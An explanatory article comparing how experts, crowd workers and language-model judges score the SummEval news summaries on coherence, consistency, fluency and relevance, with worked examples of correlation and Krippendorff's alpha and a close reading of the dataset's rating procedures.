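# Why experts, crowd workers and language models score the same summaries differently on the same metrics

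## The four metrics, the three kinds of rater and how agreement is measured

People who build summarization systems evaluate summaries to tell whether a new system is better than an old one. A common method is to have raters read an article and its summary, then score the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a public collection of such scores. Experts and crowd workers followed the same instructions to score the same machine-written news summaries on four metrics: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

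The two groups often ended up far apart. One of the summaries is about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. Its facts are right, but the system that wrote it got stuck in places. The incident was "caught on camera camera camera", and the guard drops his rifle twice in one sentence. These are the average scores it received:

| Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
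|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Five crowd workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts found this summary truthful but thought some of its sentences were very bad. The crowd workers rated it middling on all four metrics. Why are the scores so different when both groups had the same text, rating scale and metric names?

### The raters

The experts in SummEval had written research on summarization. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The third kind of rater, the language-model judge, came into use later. It is a language model that receives the summary, a description of the metric and usually the article, and outputs a number.

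Developers want such judges because automatic metrics are crude and human readers are slow and expensive. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, which is a poor guide to whether the sentences follow from one another. Fabbri and colleagues found that most automatic metrics matched the experts worst on coherence. Human readers do better, but *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) names cost, time and scale as the bottlenecks that language-model judges could remove. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge built on GPT-4o evaluated summaries of support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators. It also matched an expert auditor's labels better than they did on almost every measure, though these were yes-or-no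 questions, which leave less room for interpretation than a five-point scale. Current models are still used to score summaries from 1 to 5. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families did so on four dimensions.

Replacing human raters with language models makes sense only if both are scoring the same thing, which Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) doubt in *Rating Roulette*. They ran three language models on SummEval and found that experts, crowd workers and each of the models spread their scores differently over the scale. They concluded that each kind of rater follows its own internal definition of a metric, and that this puts "a strict cap" on how far the raters can agree. If this is right, a better model will improve agreement only up to a point, and a developer has to decide whose definition to adopt.

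### The metrics

Coherence is how well a summary's sentences fit together, with each building on the last instead of adding another unconnected fact. A summary that opens with "he quickly got up" and only later mentions a guard, or a fall, should lose points for coherence even if each sentence is fine on its own.

Consistency is factual agreement with the source article, so everything in the summary has to follow from the article, not from outside knowledge. A summary that says the guard fainted should score low, because the article says he slipped.

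Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences: grammar, capitalization, formatting. "Camera camera camera" is a fluency fault.

Relevance is how well a summary covers the important content of its source. A summary that is mostly about the metal plates on the guard's boots and omits the fall has low relevance.

Two careful raters could read these definitions and still penalize different things. Fabbri and colleagues told their raters to penalize redundancy under relevance, yet the experts gave the plainly redundant summary of the guard's fall 4.3 for relevance and took the points off fluency instead. The wording of relevance also differs slightly within the study. The rating form asked whether the summary held all the important points and only those, while the definition in the body of the paper stresses the "only". A very short summary that leaves out half the story passes the paper's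 definition but fails the form's.

### Correlation and agreement

Haldar and Hockenmaier based their conclusion on a comparison of score distributions. A score distribution is the share of ratings at each point of the scale, for one kind of rater and one metric. It doesn't show which summary got which score. Two raters who each give one 2 and one 5 have identical distributions, even if they gave the 5 to different summaries.

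To find out whether raters match summary by summary, researchers use either a correlation or a measure of agreement, and the two can come apart completely. Take five invented summaries, scored for one metric by three invented raters:

| Summary | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely one set of scores follows another along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. B always scores exactly two points below A, so the correlation between A and B is a perfect 1, although they never once give the same score. C gives the same score as A three times out of five and is never more than a point away, but the correlation between A and C is only 0.71. (Spearman's correlation does the same job on rankings instead of raw scores, and it has the same blind spot.)

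A developer who only needs to know which summaries are better can use B in place of A. But one who discards every summary scored below 3 will lose three of the five with B and none with A.

Correlation can miss differences in leniency in real grading data too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure the models were nearly interchangeable. But the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points.

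### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement, how often two raters give the same score, is inflated because some scores match by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a yes-or-no task where 95% of all labels are the same answer. Two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than guessing. The inflation is large in practice too. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 judge models matched the reference verdict in 85% of cases on MT-Bench, a test where judges pick the better of two conversations, but Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient that corrects for chance, was only 0.51.

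Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of raters, missing scores and different kinds of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement, the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same text, and D_e is the expected disagreement, the average distance between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. If raters always agree, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as much as random pairing would produce, alpha is 0. It can also go below 0, when they disagree more than that.

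Raters A and B make an easy case to work by hand. Let the distance between two scores be their difference squared. A and B are always two points apart, so every summary contributes 4, and D_o = 4. For D_e, put all ten scores in one pool: 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. Ten scores make 45 possible pairs:

| Difference between the two scores | Number of pairs | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
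| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 68 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| All | 45 | | 180 |

So D_e = 180 / 45 = 4, and α = 1 − 4/4 = 0. The two raters' scores correlate perfectly, but the raters agree only as much as they would by chance. For A and C, the same steps give D_o = 0.4, D_e = 1.33 and an alpha of 0.70. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, gives the usual convention that an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good, so the agreement between A and C is just acceptable.

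Correlation ignores a constant gap between raters, as A and B illustrate, while alpha takes it into account. This is a better reason to prefer alpha than the one Haldar and Hockenmaier give, which is that correlation, like raw accuracy, does not correct for chance. Their objection is right about accuracy but slightly odd about correlation, since two raters who score at random will correlate at around zero anyway.

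The result also depends on how the distance between two scores is measured. Nominal distance treats scores as labels, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Interval distance is the squared difference used above, which assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Ordinal distance assumes only that the scores have an order. It is the square of the number of ratings in the pool that lie between the two scores, where ratings equal to either score count as half. If nearly every score on a metric is a 4 or a 5, the ordinal distance from 4 to 5 is much bigger than the distance from 1 to 2.

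For A and B, alpha is −0.22 with nominal distance, −0.05 with ordinal and 0 with interval. In a larger example from Krippendorff, with four observers and twelve items, the same scores give 0.743, 0.815 and 0.849. In both examples, alpha is higher with ordinal distance than with nominal, because giving big disagreements more weight raises the expected disagreement as well as the observed. Haldar and Hockenmaier expect this extra weight to lower alpha in many cases. The choice of distance matters when comparing published figures for SummEval, because Fabbri and colleagues used interval distance, while Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal, which is probably the safer choice for a 1 to 5 scale. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also recommends a coefficient that takes order into account for such scores.

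### Three possible causes

A low alpha shows that raters disagree but not why. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson's correlation, Cohen's kappa and alpha for several models on SummEval. It found that the three measures followed broadly similar patterns and concluded that they reveal little about the source of the disagreement, which could have at least three causes.

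Raters may differ in strictness or in how they use the scale. Suppose two raters agree that a summary's only fault is one clumsy sentence, but one gives it a 4 for fluency and the other gives it a 2. They differ in strictness, but they would still put any set of summaries in the same order. Differences in scale use include habits such as never giving a 1 or a 5. Both kinds of difference are common and fairly easy to correct. For example, adding two points to each of B's scores in the table above gives A's scores. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that nine language models differed from human raters in both severity and scale use when rating hate speech.

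Ratings also contain noise. A rater may give a summary 4 for relevance on Monday and 3 on Thursday without having changed their opinion. Language models are also inconsistent, because they normally choose words with some randomness. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked Llama 3.1 the same yes-or-no questions about factual errors three times, the alpha between its sets of answers was only 0.33, compared with 0.79 for the newer Qwen 3. Averaging many ratings reduces noise but doesn't correct for strictness, because a strict rater's scores are consistently lower.

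The remaining possibility is that raters define the metric differently. Suppose an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, and one summary repeats the error while another silently corrects it. A rater who checks summaries against the article gives the first a 5 for consistency and the second a 2. A rater who checks them against her own knowledge of history does the reverse. SummEval's definition favors the first rater, but the second isn't being careless, and averaging scores or adding points to them won't resolve the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* argues more generally that the criteria for many rating items allow several valid interpretations, so more than one score can be reasonable.

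The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to pull separate scores together, so that a rater who dislikes a summary marks it down on all four metrics. Similar scores across metrics don't prove a halo, because good summaries tend to be good in several ways at once. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained between essay sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality. Across six cheaper language models, asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. So part of the halo, at least in those models, came from asking for all the scores at once.

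The treaty example also shows a weakness in the argument from score distributions. Its two raters hold opposite definitions of consistency, yet each gives one 2 and one 5, so their distributions are identical. Raters A and B could use exactly the same definition and their distributions would still differ. Noise also changes a distribution by spreading the scores out. The different distributions that Haldar and Hockenmaier found are therefore compatible with different internal definitions, but they don't establish that the definitions differ.

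The scores for the guard's summary are just as hard to interpret. Strictness alone can't explain them, since the crowd workers were harsher than the experts on consistency and more lenient on fluency. A habit of staying near the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. So would a halo effect, which Fabbri and colleagues suspected in the crowd scores generally. For this summary, they suggested more specifically that the crowd workers mistook the repeated words for a problem of factual consistency. Noise may also have contributed, because a rater who means to give a 5 can only err downward.

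## The original SummEval scores from experts and crowd workers

Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval from 100 news stories picked at random from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection for training and testing summarizers. They gathered a summary of each story from 16 systems, most of them released between 2017 and 2019, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary on all four metrics, which produced 51,200 scores.

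Four of the systems were extractive, meaning they copied whole sentences from the article. The simplest, LEAD-3, copies the first three. The other twelve were abstractive, meaning they wrote their own sentences, though most borrowed heavily from the source. This difference affects consistency scores, because a copied sentence can hardly contradict the article it came from. The experts' average consistency scores for the extractive systems ranged from 4.97 to 4.99 out of 5, while the lowest-scoring abstractive system averaged 3.27.

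### The rating task

Fabbri and colleagues hired only crowd workers who were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and had at least 10,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of 97% or more. They paid about $12 an hour. A high approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted a worker's output, but not that the worker can judge a summary. Two of the three experts had written summarization papers for academic conferences, and the third had written one as part of a senior thesis.

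Experts and crowd workers used the same web form. Each rater read an article and then scored about half a dozen summaries side by side. Every group of summaries included the reference, the human-written summary that comes with the article, so that raters had the same point of comparison each time. The form shuffled the groups, and the order within them, separately for each rater, so raters couldn't agree just because a particular summary always came first.

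The reference was a poor standard for comparison, though. Many references in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points run together into a paragraph, and some include "click here" links to other stories. The experts scored the references an average of 3.26 for coherence, 4.47 for consistency, 4.79 for fluency and 3.77 for relevance. LEAD-3 scored higher on all four. A rater who treated the reference as a model summary would have scored the rest of the group quite differently from a rater who judged it like any other summary.

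### Two versions of the definitions

The definitions in the paper are longer than those on the form, and in places they differ in substance:

| Metric | In the paper | On the rating form |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Well organized; builds from sentence to sentence and isn't a heap of related facts | Sentences fit together and sound natural; consider the summary as a whole |
| Consistency | Every statement follows from the article; penalize invented facts | Facts match those in the article; nothing untrue made up |
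| Fluency | No formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical |
| Relevance | Only important information; penalize redundancy and excess | All the important points, and only those |

The form's entry for coherence ends with an instruction to consider "the quality of the summary as a whole", which a crowd worker could reasonably take as a request for an overall grade. The entry for consistency includes the phrase "all facts accurately". This probably means all the facts in the summary, but a worker who took it to mean all the facts in the article would mark down a short, truthful summary for leaving some out.

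The paper's definition of fluency lists formatting and capitalization among the possible faults, but the form mentions neither. The experts seem to have ignored them too, if they saw the summaries as printed in the paper. The summaries of the guard's fall appear there entirely in lowercase, with stray spaces before the full stops, yet one of them got a perfect 5.0 for fluency.

Redundancy is hard to score because the form's definition of relevance doesn't mention it. A crowd worker who came across "camera camera camera" had to decide which metric's score to lower. The experts had the same form, but they probably already knew the longer definitions, since the wording for coherence and fluency comes from the Document Understanding Conference, an earlier series of summarization evaluations. The two groups may therefore have applied different definitions even though their instructions were identical.

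### The experts' second round

The crowd workers scored each summary once. The experts went through a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's first-round scores. An expert had to recheck a score that was more than two points away from a colleague's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If a gap of more than two points didn't fit that pattern, all three experts looked again. For example:

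| First-round scores | Largest gap | Who looks again |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 3 | The expert who gave the 2 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 4 | All three |
| 5, 5, 3 | 2 | Nobody |

In the first round, when everyone worked alone, the experts, who had written about summarization, agreed with each other less (alpha of 0.413) than the crowd workers did (0.492). After the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.713.

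Some of the rise must come from corrected mistakes. An expert who overlooked a false claim that both colleagues caught would notice it on a second look. But an expert who had a good reason for giving a 2 might also give way on seeing that both colleagues gave a 5. Fabbri and colleagues recognized that scores could drift toward the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical and discuss contested cases. They had no comparison group of experts who rechecked the same scores without seeing anyone else's, so we can't tell how much of the rise was correction and how much was deference. Even a blind recheck would probably have raised alpha somewhat, because a score far out of line is more likely than most to be a mistake.

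The rule also targeted the disagreements that lower alpha the most. Alpha with interval distance squares each gap, so the scores 5, 5 and 2 contribute an average squared difference of (0 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6, nine times as much as 5, 5 and 4. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) tabulates the means and standard deviations of the released scores. From these figures, the expected disagreement among the experts is about 2.65 with the four metrics pooled. At that level, observed disagreement has to fall by about 0.8 to raise alpha by 0.30, and changing 5, 5, 2 to 5, 5, 5 in 13% of cases would be enough. This estimate is rough, because the expected disagreement was probably higher in the first round, but it shows that the experts could have reached 0.713 while leaving the great majority of their scores unchanged.

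The figure of 0.713 therefore measures agreement among three experts who had compared notes, while 0.492 measures agreement among crowd workers who hadn't. The fair way to test whether experts agree better than crowd workers is to compare the experts' first-round figure of 0.413 with the crowd workers' 0.492. *Summarization Repository* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the documentation for the released data, calls the experts "independent", which was only true of the first round. Later researchers have relied on the higher figure. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, a paper about an automatic metric, give the improved agreement as a reason to trust the experts' scores. They leave out the crowd workers' scores and describe doing so as the usual practice.

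### How the scores are spread

The experts' and crowd workers' score distributions look very different. In the table below, reliability is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from the summaries rather than from noise or differences between raters. The last column comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, which counted a summary as acceptable on a metric if the experts rated it 4 or 5. The rest of the table comes from Choi and colleagues.

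| Metric | Crowd mean (standard deviation) | Expert mean (standard deviation) | Crowd reliability | Expert reliability | Acceptable to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.81 (0.93) | 3.41 (1.23) | 0.494 | 0.573 | 59.1% |
| Consistency | 3.82 (0.96) | 4.66 (0.95) | 0.495 | 0.899 | 90.4% |
| Fluency | 3.72 (0.93) | 4.67 (0.81) | 0.483 | 0.727 | 92.9% |
| Relevance | 3.95 (0.88) | 3.78 (1.00) | 0.478 | 0.468 | 78.9% |

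The experts' scores vary much more from one metric to the next than the crowd workers' scores, which barely change. The experts found most of the summaries truthful and grammatical but thought many lacked coherence, which is plausible for systems that copy sentences from different parts of an article.

Because the crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on coherence and relevance but lower ones on consistency and fluency, an overall difference in strictness can't alone explain why the means differ. The crowd workers' individual scores were about as spread out as the experts' on consistency and slightly more spread out on fluency, so they weren't simply staying near the middle of the scale.

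The experts scored consistency almost as pass or fail. If the 9.6% of summaries they found unacceptable averaged 2, the others must have averaged 4.94 to produce an overall mean of 4.66. The experts' scores clustered near the top of the scale largely because the systems copied sentences from the source articles. But the crowd workers read the same copied sentences and gave an average score of only 3.82, so they must have marked down many summaries in which the experts found nothing false.

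The experts' scores are highly reliable for consistency but not for relevance. Choi and colleagues put the experts' advantage over the crowd on relevance at −0.010, with a confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.034, so the experts showed no advantage. The released expert scores appear to come from after the second round, so even consultation doesn't seem to have helped the experts agree more than the crowd workers about what was important in an article. Fabbri and colleagues also found that relevance and coherence remained the experts' most disputed metrics, and thought this might be because both are subjective.

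These differences make a single alpha for all four metrics hard to interpret. The four expert reliabilities average 0.667, below the published 0.713. The published alpha probably pools the metrics, which raises the experts' alpha because they agree that summaries are generally more fluent than coherent. Pooling the figures in the table gives about 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.73 for the experts, close to the published values. Pooling hardly changes the crowd workers' alpha because their mean scores are almost the same on every metric.

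### Three summaries of the same fall

Fabbri and colleagues published the scores for three summaries of the story about the guard. The first has no obvious faults. The second contains the sentence "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover", with "manhole cover" in place of "camera". The third is the summary with "camera camera camera".

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
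|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious faults | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| "Caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| "Camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts distinguished between the metrics. The sentence about the manhole cover is grammatical but absurd, and they gave that summary 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The summary also opens with a tourist recording the scene, followed by "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who falls. Fabbri and colleagues link the lower coherence score to this kind of unclear pronoun.

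The crowd workers hardly reacted to either problem. They gave the manhole-cover summary the same score for fluency as the faultless one, only 0.4 less for consistency, and slightly more for relevance. Stranger still, their scores for the faultless summary are below their averages for the whole dataset on all four metrics.

The crowd scores don't fit very well with Fabbri and colleagues' suggestion that the crowd workers mistook the repeated words in the third summary for a factual problem. Of the four crowd scores for that summary, fluency is the lowest, at 2.8, and consistency ties for the highest, at 3.2. Compared with their usual averages, the crowd workers scored it 0.9 lower on fluency, 0.8 lower on both coherence and relevance, and 0.6 lower on consistency. They seem to have marked the summary down on everything, perhaps slightly more on fluency, where the experts also found fault.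 The low consistency score is wrong by the study's definition, but a general dislike of the summary would explain it as well as a misunderstanding of the word "consistency" would.

That would be a halo effect, which Fabbri and colleagues suspected because crowd workers disagreed with one another by about the same amount on all four metrics. The near-identical means and reliabilities in Choi and colleagues' table are also consistent with a halo effect. But this evidence is indirect. A halo effect makes the four scores for one summary rise and fall together, and even four unrelated sets of scores could have the same mean, spread and level of disagreement. A proper test would measure how strongly the crowd workers' scores for the same summary correlate across metrics, and compare those correlations with the experts'.

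The published examples only suggest that crowd workers distinguish less between metrics than experts do. In the three cases above, the crowd workers' four averages for a summary lie 0.4 to 0.8 points apart, while the experts' are up to 3.3 points apart. But the crowd workers did distinguish between metrics for a reference summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao, in the opposite direction to the experts. The summary ends with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The crowd workers gave it 3.0 for fluency and 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 5.0 and 2.3.

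### Two groups that agree only among themselves

Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary and calculated Pearson's correlation between the averages. It was close to 0, so the crowd workers' scores for a summary were almost no help in predicting the experts' scores. This is much more surprising than the difference in distributions, because the crowd workers agreed with each other moderately well, which means their scores weren't random.

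Fabbri and colleagues didn't break the result down by metric, but Choi and colleagues' figures allow this because they include the reliability of all eight raters together. Eight raters form 28 pairs, of which 10 are pairs of crowd workers, 3 are pairs of experts and 15 are mixed. On consistency, ignoring constant differences in strictness, the average correlation is 0.276 over all pairs, 0.495 between crowd workers and 0.902 between experts. (Reliability can stand in for the average correlation here because the two groups' scores are about equally spread out.) The correlations over all pairs add up to 28 × 0.276 = 7.73. The crowd pairs and expert pairs account for 10 × 0.495 + 3 × 0.902 = 7.66. That leaves 0.07 for the 15 mixed pairs, an average correlation of about 0.005 between experts and crowd workers.

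The same method, adjusted for unequal spread, puts the correlation between the crowd average and the expert average at about 0.04 for coherence, 0.01 for consistency, 0.05 for fluency and 0.07 for relevance.

Li and colleagues' results look just as bad for the crowd workers. The experts agreed with 90% of the crowd's acceptable ratings for consistency, but they accepted 90.4% of all the summaries. They agreed with 8% of the crowd's unacceptable ratings, slightly below the 9.6% of all summaries they found unacceptable. The crowd did a little better than chance on coherence, where the experts agreed with 46% of its unacceptable ratings and found 40.9% of all summaries unacceptable. The experts' judgments were at least partly predictable from the text, since the experts agreed with 65% of GPT-4's unacceptable ratings for consistency.

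Noise can't be the main reason for the near-zero correlation between expert and crowd scores. The average of five raters who agree this well is fairly stable, so noise alone would allow a correlation far above zero. A difference in strictness isn't the reason either, because a constant gap between the two groups' scores doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

A halo effect would explain why the crowd workers' scores are so similar across metrics, but not why they are unrelated to the experts'. If the crowd workers had given each summary the same overall grade on all four metrics, that grade should still be related to the experts' overall opinion. Son and colleagues averaged each group's scores over all four metrics and plotted one group against the other, and the two sets of averages still looked unrelated. Their plot also counts against the idea that the crowd workers noticed the same faults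 as the experts but penalized them under the wrong metric, because moving a penalty from fluency to consistency doesn't change the overall average.

A difference in definitions would therefore have to be extreme. The crowd workers would need a shared idea of a good summary that had almost nothing to do with coherence, truthfulness, grammar or coverage as the experts saw them. This could happen if many of them skimmed or skipped the article and judged by something superficial, such as length. In Son and colleagues' data, summary length correlates at only 0.04 with the experts' scores for coherence, 0.10 with consistency, 0.00 with fluency and 0.21 with relevance. Raters who rewarded length would agree with one another but hardly at all with the experts. Length alone doesn't fit perfectly, because it would predict a higher correlation between the two groups on relevance than 0.07, but another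 surface feature, or a mixture of them, might fit better.

### Scores attached to the wrong summaries

The released file may also pair the crowd scores with the wrong summaries. The form showed the summaries in a different order to each rater, so Fabbri and colleagues had to match every score to its summary afterward. If the matching had gone wrong separately for each crowd worker, the workers would no longer appear to agree with each other. But if an error moved all five workers' scores for a summary together, their alpha would stay at 0.49 while their correlation with the experts fell to about zero, as it does in the data.

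The documentation for the released data doesn't mention any such problem. It records an update to the file of human scores, but the stated purpose was to add missing models and the results of automatic metrics. The guard examples are weak evidence against a mix-up. The crowd workers gave their highest overall average to the faultless summary and their lowest to the one with the repeated words, but these are only three hand-picked summaries. A better test would be whether the crowd scores fall when a summary contains an obvious defect, such as the same word three times in a row, since they shouldn't fall if they belong to other summaries.

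A mix-up of this kind wouldn't affect the score distributions, so the crowd workers' average for consistency would still be 3.82, against the experts' 4.66. But we could then learn nothing from the near-zero correlation about how crowd workers judge summaries. Until someone rules out a mix-up, the correlation is poor evidence that the two groups define the metrics differently.

### Who the five crowd workers are

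The five crowd scores released for each summary probably came from a larger, changing group of workers, not from the same five people scoring all 1,600 summaries. Choi and colleagues calculated reliability in two ways, one that counts constant differences in strictness between raters as error and one that ignores them. The three experts differ in strictness, so their reliability on coherence is 0.573 with those differences counted and 0.631 without. For the crowd workers, the two values never differ by more than 0.0001 on any metric, as would be expected if each of the five sets of scores combined ratings from many workers.

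"Crowd worker 1" is probably a slot that different workers filled for different summaries, since five individuals would hardly all be equally strict on all four metrics. Each slot would then contain a mixture of lenient and strict people, which would explain why the slots have the same average. This is compatible with the documentation, which states that five independent workers scored each summary and doesn't mention any identifiers for individual workers.

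If the five crowd annotators are slots filled by different workers, nobody can adjust the scores for each worker's strictness. The differences between lenient and strict workers then look like noise and make the crowd workers' reliability lower than it would be with that adjustment.

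## Three language models score the same summaries

Since the crowd workers' scores barely predict the experts', a language model's scores can't agree closely with both. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested which group's scores the models match, and how consistently each model scores the same summaries. They had three models score SummEval: Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which is a smaller Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1.

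Each model scored every summary in three separate runs with the same settings, which left some randomness in the output. Each metric had its own prompt and was scored in a separate call, which removes one likely source of a halo effect. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs, but the extra runs made no significant difference to how closely a model's scores agreed across runs.

### What the models read

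The models read shorter definitions than the human raters did, followed by a few steps to take before scoring:

| Metric | Definition in the prompt | Steps before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Well structured and logically organized | Find the article's key points; check that the summary presents them clearly and logically |
| Consistency | Doesn't contradict the article; penalize invented facts | Read both texts; look for factual errors |
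| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice, sentence structure | Read the summary; look for language problems that make it harder to read |
| Relevance | Only important information; penalize redundancy | Read both texts; assess how well the summary covers the key points |

Some of these instructions differ in substance from what the humans read. The steps for coherence mention the article's key points, so a model could lower the coherence score of a well-organized summary for leaving one out, which is a fault of relevance. The fluency prompt lists punctuation and spelling, which the human raters' form didn't mention. The experts seem to have ignored stray spaces and missing capitals, but a model following this prompt might penalize them.

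The fluency prompt also left out the article. Without it, a model can't distinguish an unusual name from a typing error, even though a sentence's grammar doesn't depend on its source. The human raters had the article for all four metrics and compared several summaries side by side, while the models scored one at a time.

One summary in the dataset ends by claiming that a 14-year-old footballer "has attracted interest from Barcelona to Barcelona". The summary scored 5 for consistency and 4 for fluency. A model given the short prompts could reasonably penalize that sentence for word choice under fluency, for redundancy under relevance, or for both. If its scores then differ from a human's, the reason may be the prompt rather than the model's own definitions of the metrics.

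### Experts and crowd workers, metric by metric

Haldar and Hockenmaier also recalculated the human raters' agreement for each metric separately, using alpha with ordinal distance. The experts' alpha was 0.798 for consistency, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. These are lower than the reliabilities from Choi and colleagues' figures for the same experts, particularly for fluency (0.727). Ordinal distance probably explains much of the difference, since nearly all the experts' fluency scores are 4s and 5s.

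The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every metric. They agreed with each other more than the experts did on relevance, although Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the crowd workers' agreement as uniformly lower and attribute this to a weaker grasp of the task.

Experts and crowd workers agreed with each other much less. Their highest alpha was 0.247, for relevance. Even that is higher than expected, because the two groups' average scores are almost uncorrelated, which should put alpha at about 0 or lower.

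Haldar and Hockenmaier say they calculated alpha using only pairs of one expert and one crowd worker. If they also included pairs from the same group, Choi and colleagues' figures would give an alpha of about 0.23 for relevance and 0.18 to 0.22 for the other three metrics, which fits the published maximum well. Same-group pairs may therefore have been included by mistake, and the real agreement between experts and crowd workers may be close to zero. The same mistake would make the alphas between models and experts too high on consistency, because experts agree well with each other on that metric, as do repeated runs of the better models.

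### Models and experts

The highest agreement between a model and the experts was 0.726, on consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that this is below the usual threshold of 0.8. The experts' agreement with one another on consistency was also just below 0.8, so the best model agreed with them on this metric almost as well as they agreed among themselves.

Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek distillation agreed with the experts much better than Llama did. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, so its advantage must come from something other than size, such as newer training or the reasoning it does before answering. Haldar and Hockenmaier nevertheless cite Qwen 3 as an example of how larger models can improve agreement. None of the models agreed well with the crowd workers.

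On coherence, the models' agreement with the experts was modest. On fluency it was low and in some cases negative. Alpha can be negative even when a model and an expert rank the summaries the same way, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the models preferred the summaries the experts disliked. Suppose an expert gives nine summaries a 5 for fluency and the tenth a 2, while a model gives the nine a 4 and the tenth a 1. The model is one point stricter on every summary, and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Alpha is 0.55 with interval distance. It falls to −0.27 with ordinal distance because nearly all the scores in the pool are 4s and 5s.

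The experts gave 93% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for fluency, so their scores are about as lopsided as those in this example. A model that took off one point for punctuation from almost every summary could therefore get a negative alpha even if it ranked the summaries much as the experts did.

Results for other small models suggest that something like this does happen. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models' scores on SummEval with human scores, using both Spearman's correlation, which ignores strictness, and Cohen's kappa, which doesn't. These are the results for two models from the Qwen3 family and two from Microsoft's Phi-4 family:

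| Model | Coherence, Spearman | Coherence, kappa | Fluency, Spearman | Fluency, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.466 | 0.208 | 0.344 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.599 | 0.427 | 0.370 | 0.107 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.405 | 0.019 | 0.372 | 0.032 |
| Phi-4 | 0.619 | 0.472 | 0.423 | 0.223 |

Phi-4-mini's kappa is close to zero on both metrics, so it matched the human scores hardly more often than chance would. But it ranked the summaries in an order moderately similar to the human one. On fluency, the larger Qwen model ranked the summaries slightly better than the smaller one but matched the human scores much worse. Fluency also had the lowest correlation for seven of the eight models in the full comparison, so strictness can't be the only problem. One likely reason is that most of the summaries are fluent, which leaves few real differences to detect.

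### How well each model agrees with itself

A model can't reliably reproduce anyone else's scores if its own change from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated alpha between each model's three runs and found that it varied greatly by metric. Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek distillation had high alphas on coherence and consistency but very low ones on fluency. Llama had the highest alpha of the three on fluency, though it was still low, and did not rank first on any other metric.

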